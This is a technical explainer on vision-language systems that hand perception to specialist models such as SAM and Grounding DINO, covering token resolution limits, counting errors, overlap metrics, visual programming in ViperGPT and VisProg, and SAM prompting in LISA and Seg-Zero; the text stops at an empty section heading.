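# Separating perception from reasoning in vision-language systems with segmentation and detection models

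## What the separate vision models do and why to use them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. When someone asks it about a photograph, one network extracts what the picture contains, works out what the question requires and writes the answer. An alternative is to leave the extraction to specialist vision models, each of which does a single perceptual task, such as detecting objects, outlining them or estimating their distance from the camera. A reasoning model, which may be a plain language model or a VLM, then uses their boxes, outlines and measurements to answer the question. These systems often use SAM, from Meta, which outlines objects, and Grounding DINO, from the International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA) and its partners, which finds objects named in text.

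Suppose a photograph shows a desk, and the question is "is the mug nearest the laptop full?" Perception involves finding the laptop and every mug, and measuring the distances between them. Reasoning involves working out that the question is about one mug among several, that distance from the laptop determines which one, and that only that mug's contents matter. A detector returns a bounding box for each object, in pixels. The laptop spans 400 to 800 across and 200 to 500 down. Mug A spans 320 to 380 across and 320 to 400 down, and mug B spans 570 to 630 across and 530 to 610 down. Measured between edges, mug A is nearest, at 20 pixels from the laptop compared with 30 for mug B. Measured between centres, mug B is nearest, at 220 pixels compared with 250 for mug A. Even with perfect boxes, choosing the right measure of "nearest" requires reasoning. Neither measure accounts for depth. A mug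 that touches the laptop in the picture may be a metre behind it, and detecting that would require a depth estimator.

Judging whether a mug is full takes both perception and reasoning. The pixels show whether dark liquid reaches the rim, but whether two-thirds counts as full depends on why somebody asked. A system might pass a crop of the chosen mug back to a VLM for that judgement, in which case only some of the perception has moved out of the VLM.

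### How a VLM turns a picture into tokens

Many current VLMs chain a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, a design that *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes formally. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector of numbers for each. The connector converts those vectors into the kind of tokens the language model uses for words, often merging neighbours to save computation. The language model then processes the image and word tokens as one sequence.

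In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, and the connector compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Each token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels, and an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens, the figure *VTCBench* (2025) gives. For an image of the same size, Google's Gemma 3 pools 4,096 patch vectors into 256 tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Each of those tokens covers 56 by 56 pixels. A mug 60 pixels wide spans about two tokens in Qwen3-VL and about one in Gemma 3. The tokens don't explicitly record how many mugs there are, where their edges lie or how wide they are. The language model has to recover this information from the vectors, and a mug 50 pixels wide may overlap exactly the same tokens as one 60 pixels wide.

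*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) measured how much fine detail survives in the encoder of Qwen3.8, a later Qwen model. The team fitted linear decoders to reconstruct the original pixels from the encoder's final tokens. Reconstruction quality fell to an R² of 0.50 for patterns that repeat 0.77 times per token, or about once every 42 pixels, and was lower for finer patterns. In one photograph, a shoe has four white stripes within 63 pixels, or about two tokens, and the model counted three. When the team enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the stripes spread over eight tokens and the model counted four. Enlargement adds no information, so the original photograph already contained the detail needed to count all four stripes.

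The same team put 6 to 20 clear shapes into a strip that the encoder turns into ten tokens. With fewer shapes than tokens, the model counted correctly 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy fell to 27% with ten shapes and to zero with twelve or more. Yet a linear classifier trained on those same ten tokens got the count right every time, so the count had reached the language model even when its answers were wrong.

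So "lost" covers two faults, and a good deal of evidence indicates that the second, where information is present but unused, is common in counting. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests models on images that contradict the familiar answer. A classifier working from encoder features distinguished four-legged animals from doctored five-legged ones with 95% accuracy, while the complete model scored 50% and gave the familiar answer almost every time. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined wrong answers of this sort in two Qwen models. In half of the smaller model's cases and 62% of the larger one's, a probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50% before the familiar count overtook it. Probes can pick up information that a model never uses, so El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues intervened directly in *The Count Is There, but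 Misaligned* (2026). Pushing a model's internal activations towards the true count raised accuracy, whereas random pushes lowered it. Their images held at most nine objects, and their models were small.

Errors about position may start earlier, in the vision encoder. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), which examined older VLMs, traced counting errors to the language model but found that the vision encoders captured the arrangement of objects poorly. The connector may also contribute, though the evidence is less clear. Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector, and in Qwen2.5-VL almost 90% of the neighbour ranking changed. But retrieval of similar bird photographs improved after this change, so a changed representation isn't necessarily a worse one.

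A detector that runs on the original pixels bypasses both faults. It has its own encoder, which may preserve detail that the VLM's tokens blur. Its output can enter the language model as ordinary text ("four mugs", with coordinates), so the model doesn't have to decode that information from image vectors. The experiments above don't establish whether the language model will follow this text when it conflicts with patterns learned in training.

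### How often current models get simple pictures wrong

Vision-language models make mistakes on images less often than the previous paragraphs might suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 prompts that people find easy, 316 of them with images. In one, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them (there are four). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try.

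The same five models scored lower on reliability. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues counted a family as passed only if a model answered every variant correctly four times out of four. The models passed 86% of families on average. Perception errors caused 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of wrong answers and miscounts 23%, and more than half of the miscounts were near misses, such as being off by one. A language model assigned these causes, which is a weakness, but a second language model from a different company put the perceptual share at 72%.

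When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for full-family reliability fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. This difference is probably the best current argument for trying a separate perception module, because if the first encoding of the picture is at fault, reasoning over it for longer can do little to help. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that encoding an image only once is a bottleneck, and treats calls to external detectors and measuring tools as the earliest stage in overcoming it.

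The exam does not test that remedy, since it allowed no tools. It also included only prompts that had caused at least one model to fail during construction, so the 73% figure describes this exam and not everyday use. The 

selection of questions affects scores a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on a single try in Humanity's First Exam. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people had solved unanimously. Astra was the best of them, but it solved 65.6% of the questions with three tries at each, and 27.5% of the counting questions. *HumanSightBench* had excluded questions that models already answered reliably, so the remaining ones are hard for models, and most of the hardest involve counting.

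### SAM: from a point or box to an outline

SAM, the Segment Anything Model, outlines whatever a user or another program points at. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues built it from three parts that differ greatly in size (*Segment Anything*, 2023).

The image encoder, a large vision transformer, does the heavy computation and runs once per image. It produces a 64-by-64 grid of feature vectors, according to *Towards Segment Anything Model (SAM) for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), with each cell representing a 16-by-16-pixel square. The prompt encoder turns the segmenter prompt into vectors. It encodes a point or box corner as its position plus a learned vector for the type of prompt. A rough mask goes through a few convolutions, and SAM adds the result to the image grid. The mask decoder uses two transformer layers to update the prompt vectors with information from the image features, and the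 image features with information from the prompt. It then scales the grid up and computes the probability that each location belongs to the object. Once the image grid exists, a new prompt takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor in a web browser. Outlining twenty mugs therefore takes one run of the image encoder and twenty runs of the much faster prompt encoder and mask decoder.

A single point is often ambiguous, since a click on the logo of a mug could mean the logo or the whole mug. A network with one output would average the possibilities into a mask that fits neither, so SAM returns three candidates, typically the whole, a part and a subpart. During training, only the candidate closest to the true mask is used to update the model, so different candidates can learn different interpretations. SAM also predicts a quality score for each candidate, which estimates its overlap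 with the true object. A mask with a high score can outline an object cleanly and still not be the one the user meant.

SAM's masks have no object labels either, and neither do the 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images in its training set. SAM generated nearly all of these training masks itself from a 32-by-32 grid of points on each image, with unstable and duplicate masks filtered out. The 2023 model accepted free text only as an early experiment, but SAM 3 takes short noun phrases directly. SAM 2, released between them, extended the design to video with a memory mechanism that relates each frame to earlier ones, so it can track an object as it moves.

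SAM and SAM 2 do best on things with a stable appearance, such as people, cars and roads. *Inspiring the Next Generation of Segment Anything Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates them on 33 datasets of objects that are defined only by their surroundings, including camouflaged animals, shadows, factory defects and lesions, and describes these objects as a weakness of the models. A tumour, for example, is identified by comparison with the healthy tissue around it, which is one reason researchers built medical versions such as MedSAM.

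### Grounding DINO: from words to boxes

Grounding DINO labels objects, which SAM does not do. It is an open-vocabulary detector, so the user can type "mug, laptop" and get boxes for both, with no fixed list of classes. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) mixes text into the detector at every stage instead of matching words to finished regions at the end.

An image network first extracts feature vectors at several scales, more than 10,000 of them for a typical picture, while a text network encodes up to 256 text tokens. Six "feature enhancer" layers then update the image and text features using each other, so that the image features reflect the words "mug" and "laptop". Attention masks keep unrelated category names from influencing one another, so that "laptop" doesn't change how "mug" is encoded.

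Next comes the selection of queries, the candidate positions from which boxes will grow. With the image features as the rows of a matrix X_I and the text features as the rows of X_T, the model computes

selected positions = Top₉₀₀( max over text tokens of X_I · X_Tᵀ ).

The model scores every image position against every text token and keeps each position's best score. The 900 positions with the highest scores become queries. A six-layer decoder refines these queries using the image and text again, then outputs a box for each query with a score for every text token.

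The detector always produces 900 candidates, even when the desk has no mug on it. Only candidates that score above a threshold count as detections, so the mug count depends partly on where the threshold is set. If it is too high, small or half-hidden mugs are missed, and if it is too low, a bowl or a pen pot may be counted as a mug. *NumBench* (2026), which uses detectors to check the number of objects in generated images, warns that confidence is lower for smaller objects, so a fixed threshold can exaggerate undercounting. It adds that different detectors may miss the same small objects, which limits the value of checking one detector against another.

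On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, Grounding DINO reached an average precision of 52.5 out of 100 without using COCO's training images, and 62.6 after training on them. (Average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and ranks correct detections above false ones.) On ODinW, a collection of more varied detection tasks, it averaged 26.1 without training on their data. That was a record at the time, but the lower score suggests that the model is less accurate beyond everyday objects.

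### Grounded SAM: the two in a chain

*Grounded SAM* (2024) connects Grounding DINO to SAM without retraining either model. Grounding DINO draws boxes around the objects described in the text, and SAM takes each box as a prompt and produces a mask. One reason to split the job is that a box takes less work to draw than an exact outline, so detectors have more good training data. Outlining an object inside a known box is also easier than finding and outlining it from words alone.

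Grounded SAM averaged 48.7 in average precision over 25 varied segmentation datasets, none of which it had trained on. UNINEXT, a unified model for many visual tasks, averaged 42.1. Results varied widely between datasets. UNINEXT did better on hands (93.7 against 70.0), puppies and cows, while Grounded SAM scored only 11.9 on brain tumours and 8.7 on rails. Replacing Grounding DINO with a larger version lowered Grounded SAM's average to 46.0.

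Errors made early in such a chain carry through to later steps. If Grounding DINO misses the mug, SAM never receives a prompt for it. If Grounding DINO boxes a bowl instead, SAM will outline the bowl, because its designers trained it to return a valid mask for any prompt. But a person can display the boxes and immediately see which step failed, which they can't do with only a single network's answer.

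Grounded SAM contains no language model and answers no questions. For the desk, it can supply masks for "mug" and "laptop", but a reasoning model has to answer any questions about them. The format of the output passed to that model affects what it can work out. *LMMs Meet Object-Centric Vision* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that boxes fit into text as four numbers but give little information about shape. Masks keep the exact boundary but are far too long to write out pixel by pixel.

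### Measuring overlap

Nearly every result on masks is measured with one of a few overlap scores. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels and a predicted mask covers 80, of which 60 lie on the object. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared area by the area that either one covers, which gives 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 60 / 120 = 0.50. The Dice score, usual in medical imaging, divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two sizes, which gives 120 / 180 = 0.67. Since Dice = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), Dice is higher than IoU for any imperfect overlap, so comparing one paper's Dice with another's IoU makes the first paper's result look better than it should.

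IoU also penalizes small objects more than large ones for the same error in position. Moving a correct box sideways by two pixels reduces its IoU to 0.96 if the box is 100 by 100 pixels, but to 0.67 if it is 10 by 10.

Averaging over a test set brings another choice. In work on reasoning segmentation, where the query describes an object only indirectly, gIoU is the mean of the per-image IoUs, and cIoU is the total intersection divided by the total union. Suppose one image has an intersection of 10 pixels and a union of 20, and another has 900 and 1,000. The IoUs are 0.50 and 0.90, so gIoU is 0.70. But cIoU is 910 / 1,020 = 0.89, because the large object swamps the small one. A method that handles big objects well and small ones badly will look better on cIoU. (The gIoU here has nothing to do with "generalised IoU", a training loss with the same abbreviation that Grounding DINO uses.)

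None of these scores measures whether the final answer was right. The reasoning model may need only a rough mask of the right mug to answer the question about the laptop, and even a perfect mask is useless if it covers the wrong mug.

### When separation pays

A simple model makes the trade explicit. Let p be the probability that the vision model's output is correct for a given question. Let r₁ be the probability that the reasoning model answers correctly when that output is correct, and r₀ the probability that it does so when the output is wrong. The accuracy of the whole system is then

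p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀.

If a VLM without tools has accuracy b, and r₁ is greater than r₀, separation pays when

p > (b − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀).

If r₁ = 0.9, r₀ = 0.3 and b = 0.7, then p must exceed 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. These numbers, like all those in the table, are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Case | r₁ | r₀ | b | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
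| Reasoning model often recovers from bad input | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Stronger VLM without tools | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Questions the VLM finds hard | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| VLM already better than r₁ | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.96 | no value suffices |

A text-only reasoning model cannot detect that a box is wrong. A VLM that still has the image can sometimes reject the wrong box, which raises r₀ and allows the detector to be less accurate. However, it can also reject a correct box, which lowers r₁.

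It's easy to overestimate p because it applies to whole questions, while published detector scores mostly apply to single objects. If answering a question requires finding four mugs and the detector finds each independently with probability 0.9, it finds all four with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66. So even a detector with a seemingly good per-object score can fall just short of the 0.67 in the starting case.

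The baseline b must also be fair, because a comparison with a VLM given a small, blurry image reveals little about the effect of separation itself. Some of the gain from a specialist model may be available without one. In *ResVision*, choosing a better image size raised the average of four VLMs over 29 benchmarks by 0.73 to 2.66 points. El-Shangiti and colleagues gained up to 15.6 points on counting by asking a model again whenever a probe of its internal state predicted an error.

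The value of b varies widely between kinds of question. On prompts like those in Humanity's First Exam, the best models already score 96% to 98%, so running a tool on every question would help only if the reasoning model almost never mishandled a correct box. On the counting questions in HumanSightBench, where the best model solved 27.5% even with three tries, a fairly unreliable detector could improve accuracy, provided it doesn't fail on the same crowded pictures as the model.

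## Programs that call vision models, in ViperGPT and VisProg

VisProg, from late 2022, and ViperGPT, from 2023, introduced the current form of this approach. In both, a language model writes a short program for each question. The program calls ready-made vision models and combines their outputs with ordinary code. Neither system requires further training. Researchers had been assembling question-specific systems from smaller parts since neural module networks in 2016, but they had to train the parts together, and the parts often failed to learn their intended tasks.

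*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) prompts Codex, an OpenAI language model for writing code, with the question and a description of the available functions, including their inputs, outputs and some examples of use. The prompt doesn't include the image. Codex writes a Python function, which the standard Python interpreter then runs on the image. In this function, `find` calls a detector, GLIP, and returns a list of crops with their box coordinates. `compute_depth` calls the depth model MiDaS and returns the median depth of a crop. `simple_query` sends a crop and a short question to BLIP-2, a VLM. Python does the sorting, counting and arithmetic. Codex writes the function before any boxes are computed, so the spatial information is passed only to the code and not back to Codex.

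VisProg, which Gupta and Kembhavi introduced in *Visual Programming* (2022), also generates its program without access to the image. Its language model, GPT-3, can use only a fixed set of 20 modules, whereas a ViperGPT program can use anything in Python, including loops over every detected object. Each line of a VisProg program names one module, its inputs and a variable for the output, and VisProg's own interpreter runs the lines in order. GPT-3 learns this format from examples in the prompt, and Gupta and Kembhavi wrote 31 of these by hand for one dataset.

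### One question, with and without a missed cup

Take the question "is the cup left of the laptop red?" and the desk from the previous section, which has one cup to the left of the laptop and another below it. A program in ViperGPT's style might be:

```python
def execute_command(image):
    scene = ImagePatch(image)
    laptop = scene.find("laptop")[0]
    cups = scene.find("cup")
    left = [c for c in cups if c.horizontal_center < laptop.left]
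    return bool_to_yesno(left[0].verify_property("cup", "red"))
```

The table shows the values of the variables during two runs. Boxes are given as left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels. The left cup is red.

| Value | Detector finds both cups | Detector misses the left cup |
|---|---|---|
| `laptop` | (400, 200, 800, 500) | (400, 200, 800, 500) |
| `cups` | (320, 320, 380, 400), (570, 530, 630, 610) | (570, 530, 630, 610) |
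| `left` | (320, 320, 380, 400), since its centre, 350, is less than 400 | empty list |
| Result | "yes" | crash, because `left[0]` does not exist |

If the last line had instead checked whether any cup in `left` is red, the program would still answer "yes" when both cups are detected. But if the detector missed the left cup, `left` would be empty and the program would return "no" without raising an error. So the same missed detection can cause a crash or a wrong answer that looks normal, depending on how the language model wrote one line.

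In VisProg's language, the program could be:

```
BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='laptop')
IMAGE0=CropLeft(image=IMAGE, box=BOX0)
ANSWER0=Vqa(image=IMAGE0, question='Is the cup red?')
RESULT=ANSWER0
```

This version doesn't use the detector to find a cup, so it can't fail because the detector missed one. But if there is no cup to the left of the laptop, the question-answering model will probably answer anyway.

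### The original results

RefCOCO tests whether a system can draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. ViperGPT scored 72.0 on one of its test splits. GLIP, the detector inside ViperGPT, scored 55.0 when given the whole phrase, and ReCLIP, another method with no training on the task, scored 58.6. OFA, a model trained for the task, scored 94.0. Surís and colleagues label the metric both IoU and accuracy, so it's unclear exactly what the 72.0 measures. Accuracy on RefCOCO usually means the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.5. The comparison with GLIP is still the most informative because it suggests how much the program and the other modules add to the same detector.

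The gains were smaller on GQA, a dataset of multi-step questions about photographs. ViperGPT answered 48.1% correctly, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2 alone. On a subset of GQA, VisProg reached 50.5%, compared with 47.8% for ViLT, the question-answering model it calls. VisProg's result came from a vote over five runs with different examples in the prompt. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%, hardly better than ViLT.

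### Hand-written examples and their replacement

Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024), in *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, reran ViperGPT's published code on RefCOCO and got 60.5. OpenAI had discontinued Codex, so they used GPT-3.5-turbo, which may explain some of the drop from the original 72.0. The prompt included 16 examples written for this dataset, with hints such as "clothing requires returning the person". Without these examples, the score fell to 46.7, below what Surís and colleagues had reported for GLIP alone. Stanic and colleagues also found fallbacks in the code, which returned an average box if a program failed to return one and passed the question to BLIP-2 if a program crashed on GQA.

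*Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) attributes ViperGPT's gains over BLIP-2 to modules selected for each task. The gains disappeared with a more general selection of modules.

Stanic and colleagues replaced the hand-written examples with automatically generated ones. They had the language model write programs, without any examples, for 16 images with questions and known answers, then used the programs that gave the best results as examples in later prompts. This raised the average IoU on RefCOCO from 42.3 to 47.3. Selecting from 100 random labelled images worked slightly better than choosing 16 by hand, so the method needs labels but no expert programmer.

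They had already gained 3.9 points by adding functions for common spatial operations, such as sorting objects from left to right. Language models often got these operations wrong. For "the second person from the right", one program correctly sorted the people from left to right but then picked the second person from the left.

### Handling tool errors

ViperGPT and VisProg have no general way to recover when a tool fails. Stanic and colleagues found that showing the language model its error message didn't help, but sampling a new program did. Lowering the detector's threshold after a failure helped more, and raised the RefCOCO score from 48.2 to 51.2. In the desk example, this might recover the missed cup, but only if the program crashes. A program that wrongly returns "no" doesn't trigger a retry. *PropTest* (2024) generates tests of properties that an answer should have, such as the right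 data type. A wrong "no" would also pass such a test, since "no" is a valid answer to the question.

*VIPACT* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) lets the reasoning model see the image throughout. GPT-4o acts as an orchestrator that plans, calls tools, reads their outputs and decides what to do next. The tools include a detector, a segmenter and a depth estimator, and can return processed images as well as text. The orchestrator can also call "specialised agents", which are VLMs with narrower instructions, such as describing one object or comparing two images. When tools disagree, GPT-4o weighs their outputs against what it sees in the image. The ToolGate experiments later measured failures of this judgement.

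VipAct scored 90.8% on the depth questions in BLINK, a benchmark of visual tasks that people find easy, compared with 64.5% for GPT-4o alone. It scored 70.0% on counting, compared with 50.8% for GPT-4o. ViperGPT and VisProg scored zero on depth, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the questions mark the relevant points with red circles. VipAct had a detector made for such marks, while the other two systems had no tool to find them.

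In an ablation without its specialist vision models, VipAct's accuracy on depth fell to 72.6%, about the same as GPT-4o when told to think step by step (73.4%). Most of the depth gain therefore came from the tools. When Zhang and colleagues hid the image from the orchestrator but left it available to the tools, accuracy on depth fell to 69.4%. On MMVP, a test built from pairs of images that are hard to tell apart using a common vision encoder, it fell from 70.7% to 54.0%, well below the 68.0% of GPT-4o alone. These results are good evidence against planning without the image, as ViperGPT and VisProg do.

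### Programs that run but split the question badly

A program can run without errors and still use its tools for tasks they can't do. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* (Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that passes "donuts on a plate" to a detector, a description too complicated for the detector to locate. A better program would find the donuts and the plate separately and then compare them.

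VisReP trains the language model on feedback from running its programs. In each round, the model writes programs for questions with known answers, the system runs them, and the model trains on those that gave the right answer. After ten rounds, CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, had improved from 50.0% to 59.2% on a sample of GQA, overtaking the larger GPT-3.5-turbo at 53.9%. The vision models didn't change, so the gain came from better programs. REVPT later applied reinforcement learning to a VLM that calls tools itself.

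This feedback is flawed because it rewards right answers reached by wrong reasoning. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, a program that guesses is right half the time. Khan and colleagues found that repeated training on such programs made accuracy fall in later rounds. They stabilised accuracy by correcting one program by hand for each type of question with declining accuracy, and using the corrected programs as examples.

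### When the VLM does better without the program

Even if programs improve, a vision model may still answer more accurately on its own. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used InternVL1.5, a newer VLM, as VisProg's question-answering model. The model scored 56.3% on GQA inside VisProg and 63.2% alone. The table compares each of several systems with one of its own component models. Scores are comparable only within a row.

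| System | Test | With programs | Component model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | RefCOCO | 72.0 | 55.0 (GLIP) |
| Stanic and colleagues | RefCOCO | 51.2 | 33.5 (OWLv2) |
| VisProg | GQA | 50.5 | 47.8 (ViLT) |
| ViperGPT | GQA | 48.1 | 44.7 (BLIP-2) |
| Stanic and colleagues | GQA | 33.4 | 40.1 (PaLI-3) |
| VisProg, rebuilt by Wan and colleagues | GQA | 56.3 | 63.2 (InternVL1.5) |

Programs clearly helped detectors find objects described by their position or attributes. On GQA, accuracy with programs was about three points higher than for ViLT or BLIP-2 alone, but about seven points lower than for PaLI-3 or InternVL1.5 alone.

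Wan and colleagues tried to close the gap by training the vision models through the program. Normally the program commits to the detector's best box, which prevents errors in the final answer from producing a training signal for the detector. They kept all the candidate boxes and computed

P(answer) = Σₖ P(answer | crop k) · P(box k).

This changes smoothly with the weights of both models, so the final answers are enough to train them. GQA accuracy rose to 58.0%, still below InternVL1.5 alone. But the trained modules transferred better to a different dataset, Open Images, scoring 44.7% compared with 42.7% for InternVL1.5 fine-tuned directly on GQA.

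*Visual Program Distillation* uses the programs only to make training data. For each question, Hu, Stretcu and colleagues (2023) sampled five programs, ran them, and kept one that gave the correct answer. A language model rewrote that program's trace, the record of every tool call and output, as reasoning in plain English. They then trained PaLI-X, a VLM, to produce both the answer and the reasoning. The trained model answers in a single pass without calling any tools.

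Hu and colleagues compared the distilled model with an otherwise identical model trained on the same questions and answers without the traces. With the traces, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.9% on GQA and from 75.4% to 76.6% on complex counting questions. The gains are modest, but the baseline is fair, and the distilled model was also much more accurate than the programs it learned from.

### Does a readable program make errors traceable?

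Surís and colleagues argue that a ViperGPT program is a fully faithful account of how the system reached its answer, because the code computes the answer directly from the intermediate values. This is true of the program, but the detector it calls is still a neural network. In the desk example, the trace shows that `cups` contained only one box. It doesn't show why the detector missed the other cup, or even that there was another cup.

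The Allen Institute for AI's *Visual Programming* slides include a trace from a program that checks whether a picture contains both ties and glasses. The trace records one tie, no glasses and the answer "no". The logic is easy to check, but a reader has to look at the picture to tell whether the glasses count is right. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a correct program looked for a squirrel, but Grounding DINO returned a box around a dog. A reader can spot this mistake by seeing the box on the image, but not by reading the code alone.

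Traces help people find which part to fix. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 per task and found that wrong programs were the main source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of samples. When Wan and colleagues repeated this in 2025 with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V3, they found very few wrong programs, and most errors came from the vision models. Traces can also help users. After people read them and reworded their instructions to VisProg, its F1 score for finding and naming objects, which accounts for both missed and false detections, rose from 63.7 to 75.7. Gupta and Kembhavi didn't test how much the score would have risen if people had reworded their instructions after seeing only the wrong result, so the traces may account for only part of the gain.

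Visual Program Distillation does not keep this kind of record. PaLI-X can still write out its reasoning, and human raters judged 87.2% of its explanations factually correct, 14.6 points more than for the version trained without traces. But the VLM itself predicts any boxes in these explanations, and it can also answer without explaining.

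## Prompting SAM from a language model, in LISA and Seg-Zero

ViperGPT and VisProg place a program between the language model and the vision models. LISA and Seg-Zero instead each use a single VLM to work out which object a request is about and then prompt SAM to outline it. LISA prompts SAM with a vector taken from inside the VLM, while Seg-Zero uses coordinates that its VLM writes as text. The form of the prompt affects how researchers can train the system and how much they can find out when it outlines the wrong thing.

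### The ReasonSeg benchmark

Both systems perform reasoning segmentation, a task that Lai, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LISA* together with a benchmark, ReasonSeg. An instruction in an ordinary dataset might be "the trash can", whereas one in ReasonSeg is "something that the garbage should be put into". Some ReasonSeg instructions are short phrases and others are long sentences. The benchmark has 1,218 image-instruction pairs, each with a reference mask, split into 239 for training, 200 for validation and 779 for testing.

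Lai and colleagues prefer gIoU, partly because cIoU fluctuates more. But even gIoU is somewhat unstable on the validation set, where one image going from a complete miss to a perfect mask adds half a point. Some reference masks are also debatable. *Revisit to Segment* (2026) shows two ambiguous requests for which ReasonSeg accepts only one mask each. One could mean a handrail or the whole railing, and the other could mean a fan's control unit or just the knob.

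### LISA's hidden vector

LISA connects LLaVA, an open VLM, to SAM. Lai and colleagues added one token to LLaVA's vocabulary to signal that a mask should follow. Asked for the garbage container, the model might reply "It is" and then produce this segmentation token. Like any token, it has a hidden vector in the model's last layer, which depends on the image, the request and the reply so far. A small network, γ, converts this vector from 4,096 numbers to 256. SAM's mask decoder then uses the result as its prompt, in place of an encoded point or box:

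h = γ(hidden vector of the segmentation token)

mask = Decoder(h, image features from SAM's encoder)

Every step in these equations is differentiable, so gradients from the mask error, which indicate how to adjust each weight, pass back through the decoder and γ into the VLM. The training loss is the sum of an ordinary language-model loss on the reply and a mask loss. The mask loss is 2.0 times a per-pixel error plus 0.5 times an overlap error based on Dice. Training updates the decoder, γ, the VLM's word embeddings and small adapter matrices inside the VLM, but SAM's image encoder stays frozen.

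Lai and colleagues trained LISA on existing datasets in which the request names or describes its target directly. Without any reasoning examples, the 7B version scored 36.8 gIoU on the ReasonSeg test set, compared with 26.1 for OVSeg, the best of the earlier systems they tested. Fine-tuning on ReasonSeg's 239 training pairs raised LISA's score to 47.3.

Although LISA's parts train together, it depends heavily on what SAM had learned separately. Training the vision backbone from scratch reduced validation gIoU from 50.7 to 35.9. Adapting SAM's encoder during training, instead of freezing it, also reduced the score, from 44.4 to 41.5. Lai and colleagues suggest that the adaptation damaged SAM's ability to generalise.

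A person using LISA can read the reply and look at the mask, but can't interpret the vector of 256 numbers that the VLM passes to the decoder. If LISA outlines the wrong mug, the VLM may have chosen the wrong mug, or the decoder may have produced the wrong mask from a vector for the right one. LISA can explain its choice in words, but the decoder doesn't receive the explanation, so the words and the mask can disagree. *Reasoning to Attend* (2024) is a separate research project that studies what the vector contains.

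### Seg-Zero's written coordinates

*Seg-Zero* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen2.5-VL as the reasoning model and SAM 2 as the segmenter. The VLM writes out its reasoning, comparing the objects in the image, and then writes the coordinates of a box around the target and two points inside it. Ordinary code extracts these eight numbers from the text and passes them to SAM 2. The points help when a box contains more than one object.

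| | LISA | Seg-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sent to the segmenter | A vector of 256 numbers | Eight coordinates: a box and two points |
| Gradient from the mask to the VLM | Yes, through the decoder and γ | None |
| Parts that training changes | Parts of the VLM, γ and the mask decoder | The VLM only |
| What a person can inspect | The reply and the mask | The reasoning, box, points and mask |

No gradient can cross Seg-Zero's link because writing a digit is a discrete choice. A digit can't change from 3 to 3.01 to make the mask slightly better. The VLM therefore learns by reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each complete answer. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to the same question (eight by default) and compares their rewards. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group, the answer's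 advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers score 5 and four score 4, the higher-scoring answers each have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A separate penalty keeps the model's behaviour from changing too much from the original.

Seg-Zero's reward has five terms, each worth one point. Two check format, one for the reasoning and one for the coordinates. Two check the box B against the true box B*:

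box reward = 1[IoU(B, B*) > 0.5] + 1[L1(B, B*) < 10 pixels],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and L1 is the distance between the two sets of coordinates. The fifth term requires the points to lie inside the box and within 100 pixels of the true points, which are the centres of the two largest circles that fit inside the mask.

Suppose the VLM writes (310, 300, 395, 412) for the left mug on the desk from earlier, whose true box is (320, 320, 380, 400). The predicted box extends past the true box on every side and has about twice its area, so the IoU is 4,800 / 9,520 = 0.504, which is just enough for the first point. The coordinates are off by 10, 20, 15 and 12 pixels, which is 57 in total or about 14 on average, so the box fails the L1 test whether L1 means the sum or the average. The box reward is 1 out of 2.

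The point test is very easy for an object this small. The mug's box is 100 pixels from corner to corner, so any point inside it is close enough to pass, even one that misses the mug. If both formats are correct, this answer would score 4 out of 5.

### Results inside and outside the training domain

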